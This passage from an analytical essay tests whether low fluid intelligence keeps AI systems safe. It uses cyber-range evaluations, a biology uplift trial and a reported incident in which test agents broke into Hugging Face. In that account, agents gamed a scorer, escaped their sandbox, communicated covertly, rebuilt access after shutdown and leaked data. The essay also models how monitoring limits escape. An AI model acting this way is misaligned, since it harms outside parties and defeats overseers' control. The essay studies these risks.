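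The table also assumes that nobody notices the failures. Suppose instead that the copies try one after another. Each attempt has a chance *s* of succeeding and a chance *d* of alerting someone who shuts the whole effort down. If neither happens, the next copy is in the same position as the last, so the overall chance of success, *P*, satisfies

$$P = s + (1 - s - d)\,P, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad P = \frac{s}{s+d}$$

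If *s* is 0.1% and *d* is 1%, the system gets out about 9% of the time, even with unlimited copies. If *d* is zero, it eventually gets out, however small *s* is. Much of the protection that A3 seems to offer therefore comes from the people watching the machine.

Developers can also retrain a system between attempts, so that the next version is familiar with an obstacle that stopped the last one. Retraining matters most for misuse, because criminals can wait for a better model. Operators have no reason to train a system to escape their control, though they may do so by mistake.

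### Attacks on simulated networks

Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.50% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but it had dangerous skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22, and in April 2026 it became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

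This contrast is slightly exaggerated, because Opus 4.6's ARC-AGI-3 score also reflects wasted moves and the limits of the official harness. But a model with almost no success at learning new games could still get halfway through an attack that would take an expert days.

AISI has since tested a version of Mythos Preview from later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be luck, but the success on Cooling Tower fits the point about retraining. AISI doesn't say what Anthropic had changed.

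These simulations leave out most of what A3 relies on. The networks are small and weakly defended, and the model starts with access to them. No security team responds, and the model loses nothing by setting off alarms, so *d* in the formula above is zero. Someone who accepts A3 could say that a well-rehearsed system should succeed under these conditions.

AISI spent five months building its next simulation, Zero Energy, a network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had beaten it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6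 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The models started with no information except their objective. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

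Zero Energy had automated protection but still no security team, human or AI. It also had no real users or cloud services. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and a set-up error gave them more access at the start than intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, said the results didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as adding that they were not evidence "that a model could evade a capable security operations team". But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

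Irregular, a company that tests AI security, found similar progress and clearer limits. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that many hacking tests use flaws with public write-ups, so a model may do well partly by repeating what it has read. Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses real phones, databases and other products, without planted flaws or hints. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed most of the medium tasks, even though all its attempts at Zero Energy had succeeded.

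These results give A3 some support. GPT-6 Astra had done far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, and of the two only Astra could break into Zero Energy. Breaking into a network without a planted route may require the ability to handle the unfamiliar. But the comparison involves very few models, and Astra is newer and may simply know more about hacking.

But this comparison supports A3 only if Astra succeeded because it has a good deal of fluid intelligence, and in that case A2 is false of Astra. If Astra succeeded without much fluid intelligence, then a system can break into a hardened network without much of it. Either way, strand A cannot show that Astra is harmless.

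### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant them to work alone and without internet access.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board. They sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These numbers may not be exact, because the investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis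 to AI tools they call "often-unreliable".

The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to find clues about how to fool the test's scorer. Many of their tasks couldn't be solved as intended, because the flaw they were supposed to use couldn't give them the code. They soon worked out the codes another way, but assumed the scorer would disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

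Some of this behaviour had already appeared in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that during one training run, the main model involved had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of its tools. The training then reinforced these habits. Unauthorized messages between agents also became more common during training. OpenAI thinks this grew out of exercises in which agents were supposed to cooperate.

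The agents also adapted. In early July OpenAI's security team noticed that a shared internal service had failed. The team rebuilt it, cancelled the agents' access and tightened the controls, which also wiped an earlier message board. The agents were back on the internet the same day and had created a new board by a different method. They also used previously unreported software flaws, which they could not have learned about from a public write-up. According to METR, the agents together reached some milestones that none could have reached alone, much as in the last row of the table above.

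The agents also made striking mistakes. Most never gave up their false belief about the scorer, and they interfered with each other's work. One agent had doubts about attacking an outside company but dropped those doubts as soon as another agent posted permission. People in groups make similar mistakes, so these mistakes don't show that the agents lacked human-like flexibility.

The agents therefore relied on both rehearsed skill and adaptation, combining practised habits and technical knowledge in new ways when something blocked them. We can't tell how much they adapted without knowing what the model had practised. Despite its low score on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol also played a smaller role, copying some of Hugging Face's private data into a public dataset. The agents did not fail at the first surprise, but OpenAI's staff didn't yet know what they were dealing with and weren't trying to contain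 a coordinated group.

### Misuse and the laboratory trial

A person who misuses AI can supply the flexibility that the machine lacks by choosing the goal, noticing when the plan fails and thinking of something else to try. The machine's low fluid intelligence is then only an inconvenience to the attacker, and it protects the public mainly from people who want the machine to do everything by itself.

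Still, a skilled model may give its user less help than its test scores suggest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading language models with their safety filters off. Nobody taught the participants the procedures.

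Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The models seem to have helped with some parts of the work. 68.8% of the people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. The people with models also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with language models and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence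 against a very large benefit from those models, but not against a moderate one.

The laboratory study also gives little support to the idea that low intelligence makes models safe. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, describes another study, in which novices did biology tasks on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both studies used some of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, according to the list in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Models of the same generation, with the same amount of fluid intelligence, helped a great deal on the computer and much less in the laboratory.

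The more likely explanation is the gap between written advice and practical work. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment. The models also gave wrong answers that novices couldn't recognize as wrong. An expert might have noticed those mistakes, and later models may make fewer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

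Hacking has no such practical barrier, since both the attacker and the target are on computers. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. The manipulative newsfeeds that Chollet warned about have no physical barrier either. A2 offers almost no protection against misuse for crimes committed through a computer.

### Accidents

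For accidents, A3 supports the opposite conclusion, because a machine that can't handle the unforeseen is more dangerous wherever the unforeseen can happen. Chollet's example of the fully self-driving car shows this. A car with excellent driving skill and no fluid intelligence might drive perfectly for a year and then do something terrible at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic against the lights.

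People can prevent such accidents by limiting what the system controls. A brittle chess program is harmless because its worst mistake only loses a game. But people tend to give a system more control as it becomes more skilled. Operators also tend to stop checking a system that performs well under ordinary conditions, even if they have never seen it in an unusual situation.

The attack on Hugging Face was an accident in this sense, since nobody at OpenAI wanted it. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. A more intelligent agent might have realized that its task was broken and reported it, or it might have found a better way to cheat. More intelligence would not have made the agents safe unless they were also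 willing to stop.

The same model, with the same intelligence, could be much safer or much more dangerous depending on how OpenAI ran it. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to break into the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT customers get. It also found that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, had it been running in July.

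### Loss of control

Low fluid intelligence protects best against a lasting loss of control, because rehearsed skill helps least in the conditions a system would face after escaping. To stay out of a test environment, it would have to find computers to run on, pay for them or steal access, and hide for months from people looking for it. Those people would keep changing their methods, and the system couldn't practise against them in advance. It would get few second chances and little feedback on its mistakes.

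The Hugging Face incident is consistent with this. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate the agents, and it began stopping the test runs that day. It later locked away the main model's parameters. The operators could stop the agents once they knew about them, so this was not a loss of control in the strict sense. Forlini (2026) does say in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents escaped OpenAI's control. For well over a week they had, because nobody who could stop them understood what they were doing.

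This delay is the main problem for A4. One of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the people who handled the July failure didn't know how serious this was. The argument from surprise depends on people noticing, understanding and responding, which took almost two months here. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current models make loss of control possible. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agreed and added that it "might be the last one we get".

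We also don't know how a model would do against people who are ready for it. Haigh's remark about security teams points to a lack of evidence, since Zero Energy had no such team. AISI has said it will build simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. If models that pass the current tests fail badly against live defenders, A3 will have much better support than it has now.

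Until then, A3 can support at most a weaker version of A4, that a system with little fluid intelligence probably couldn't stay out of human control for long if competent people were watching it. Even a short escape could do lasting harm if the system had access to something important, such as a power grid or a hospital network.
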